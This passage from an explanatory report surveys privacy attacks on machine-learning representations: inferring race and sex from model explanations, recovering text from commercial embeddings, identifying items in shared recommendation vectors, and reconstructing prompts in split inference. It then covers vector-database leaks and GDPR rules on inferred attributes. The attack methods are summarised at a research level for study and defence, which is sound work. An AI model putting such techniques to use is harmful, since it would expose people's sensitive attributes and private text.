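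Duddu and Boutet inferred race and sex from model explanations, even when the model never received those attributes as inputs. Other features act as proxies, so their contributions to a prediction differ between groups. Across four datasets and four types of model, explanations revealed more than predictions did. Adding predictions to the explanations did not reliably improve the attack and sometimes made it worse.

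*SoK* argues that the right baseline is the same adversary without the explanation and with nothing else changed. Many of the studies it covers don't use this baseline because they also introduce a better attack algorithm or more queries. It also points out that limiting queries gives little protection once someone has obtained a report, and that differentially private training protects the training records but not the customer whose prediction the report explains.

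### Stored embeddings and split inference

Elaasar and Lopes attacked embeddings from two live commercial services, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. They supplied the texts themselves, so the breach was simulated. They trained the attack on web passages, which took about 61 hours on five high-end graphics processors for OpenAI's model. Besides the health-related results given earlier, the attack recovered 24.5% of general instructions word for word from OpenAI's embeddings and 18.5% from Mistral's. All the texts were only 60 to 80 characters long. The researchers did not measure how often an attacker could recover a sensitive attribute.

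Companies that run recommendation systems often share embeddings of films or books with outside firms. Beková and Alves (2026), in *Encoded but Exposed*, tested whether the recipient could tell which item each embedding represents. Their attacker embeds a public list of titles with the same encoder and ranks the titles by how closely they match each embedding. The attack's score is the average of one divided by the correct title's rank, so a score of 1 means the correct title always comes first. With 1,000 films and embeddings made only from plot descriptions, the attack scored 0.91 against one widely used encoder. It scored 0.68 for books. Ranking at random would score less than 0.01.

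When the plots were rewritten to leave out titles, names and other identifying details, the film score fell to 0.15 for an attacker who had only titles, but an attacker with separately written plot descriptions still scored 0.46. The rewriting also made the recommendations less accurate. A film's title is not personal information, but Beková and Alves also found that identifying the items can help an attacker who knows a few of a user's ratings find that user in the data.

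The attack requires knowing which encoder the company uses. In a preliminary test, the attacker could identify it among a small set of candidates by training a network to compress and rebuild each candidate's embeddings. The network trained on the right encoder's embeddings rebuilt the leaked vectors most accurately. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) tries to identify the encoder behind a search system using only the system's public interface. Keeping the encoder's name secret is therefore weak protection, especially if the company chose a popular one.

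The evidence on split inference also comes from laboratory experiments. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) simulated a device that runs the first four layers of a language model and sends the result to a server, which tries to recover the user's prompt. The experiments used LLaMA-2 and Mistral models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and did not test a commercial product.

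One of their findings supports the earlier warning about testing defences only against the attacker used in training. Some defences add a learned adjustment to the hidden state h. In their test, this reduced the training attacker's recovery to about 50% of tokens, but a new attacker recovered more than 85% from the same data. They prove that the adjustment removes no information if it can in principle be undone. For example, adding half of h to h gives 1.5h, and dividing by 1.5 recovers the original. Their own defence instead forces the hidden state through a much shorter list of numbers, which reduced the recovery of sensitive words by 15 to 35 percentage points.

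### Recorded incidents

All these attacks are simulations in that the researchers attacked data they had chosen themselves. There seems to be no public record of a real attacker training a classifier on leaked representations to infer people's attributes.

Vector databases have leaked, however. Orca Security, a cloud security company, found several that anyone on the internet could open without a password. They contained names, medical records, national ID numbers and facial recognition data. One database of support tickets contained customers' passwords that still worked. OECD's *Sensitive Data Exposed by Unsecured AI Systems* (2024) reports that another security firm, Legit Security, found hundreds of language-model servers and vector databases that exposed emails, financial records and access keys.

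Software flaws add to the risk. ThaiCERT's *Critical ChromaDB Vulnerability Could Allow Attackers to Take Over Servers* (2026) describes a flaw in a vector database with nearly 14 million downloads a month. The flaw could let an attacker without an account run code on servers exposed to the internet.

The databases that Orca Security describes stored the original text next to the embeddings, because a search system needs the text to show results. An intruder could read it directly and had no reason to infer anything, which may largely explain why no real attribute inference attack is on record. The attack would be more useful against a database whose owner had removed the text to protect users' privacy.

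The lack of recorded attacks is only weak evidence that none have happened. Someone with a copy of the embeddings can train and run an attack model on their own computer, and the victims would see no sign of it. The same is true of a company that analyses representations it already holds.

### Inferred attributes in European data protection law

The main EU law on such analysis is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under its purpose-limitation rule, Article 5(1)(b), organisations may collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes.

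An app might send a server the representation of a face so that the server can estimate the person's age. If the operator later trains an attack model to infer race from the stored representations, it is using the data for a new purpose. Unless the person consents or a law specifically allows it, the GDPR requires the operator to show that the new purpose is compatible with the old one. The criteria include the link between the two purposes, how sensitive the data are, and the possible consequences for the person. An undisclosed inference about race would be very hard to justify under these criteria. The inferred race is itself personal data if the operator can link it to an identifiable person, even if the inference is wrong.

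Article 9 adds stricter rules for special categories of data, which include racial or ethnic origin, health, religion, sexual orientation and biometric data used to identify someone, but not gender or age. In a 2022 case about Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests, the EU's Court of Justice held that data that reveal a person's sexual orientation only indirectly, through a partner's name, also count. That reasoning plausibly extends to attributes an organisation infers from a representation, though the case did not involve machine learning.

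These rules apply only if the representation is personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. A server operator that receives it through a customer's account can usually identify the customer, but a firm that receives a table of vectors without names may argue that it can't identify anyone. Attacks that recover identity from a representation, such as Song and Shmatikov's, weaken that argument, at least for a firm with the labelled photos needed to carry one out.

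Digital Policy Alert's *Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus Regulation* summarises a European Commission proposal from November 2025 that would have tied the definition of personal data more closely to whether a given organisation is reasonably likely to have the means to identify the person. It would also have exempted some biometric data and some data used by AI from the rules on special categories. An earlier draft changed the treatment of sensitive data more generally, but the Commission dropped that part, as Newman (2025) reported in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*.

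The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), which member states discussed that February and March, restated the existing definition of personal data. France and Poland welcomed the decision to keep it in comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026). Under a narrower definition, a company that hosts embeddings but holds no names could more easily have claimed that the GDPR did not apply to it.

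Purpose limitation restricts what an organisation does with a representation, but doesn't require the representation to contain only what the task needs. The closest rule is data minimisation, in Article 5(1)(c), which limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. Stadler and colleagues' theorem suggests that a provider can't generally promise a useful representation that reveals nothing beyond the task label, but a provider can still choose an encoder that reveals less about the most sensitive attributes.
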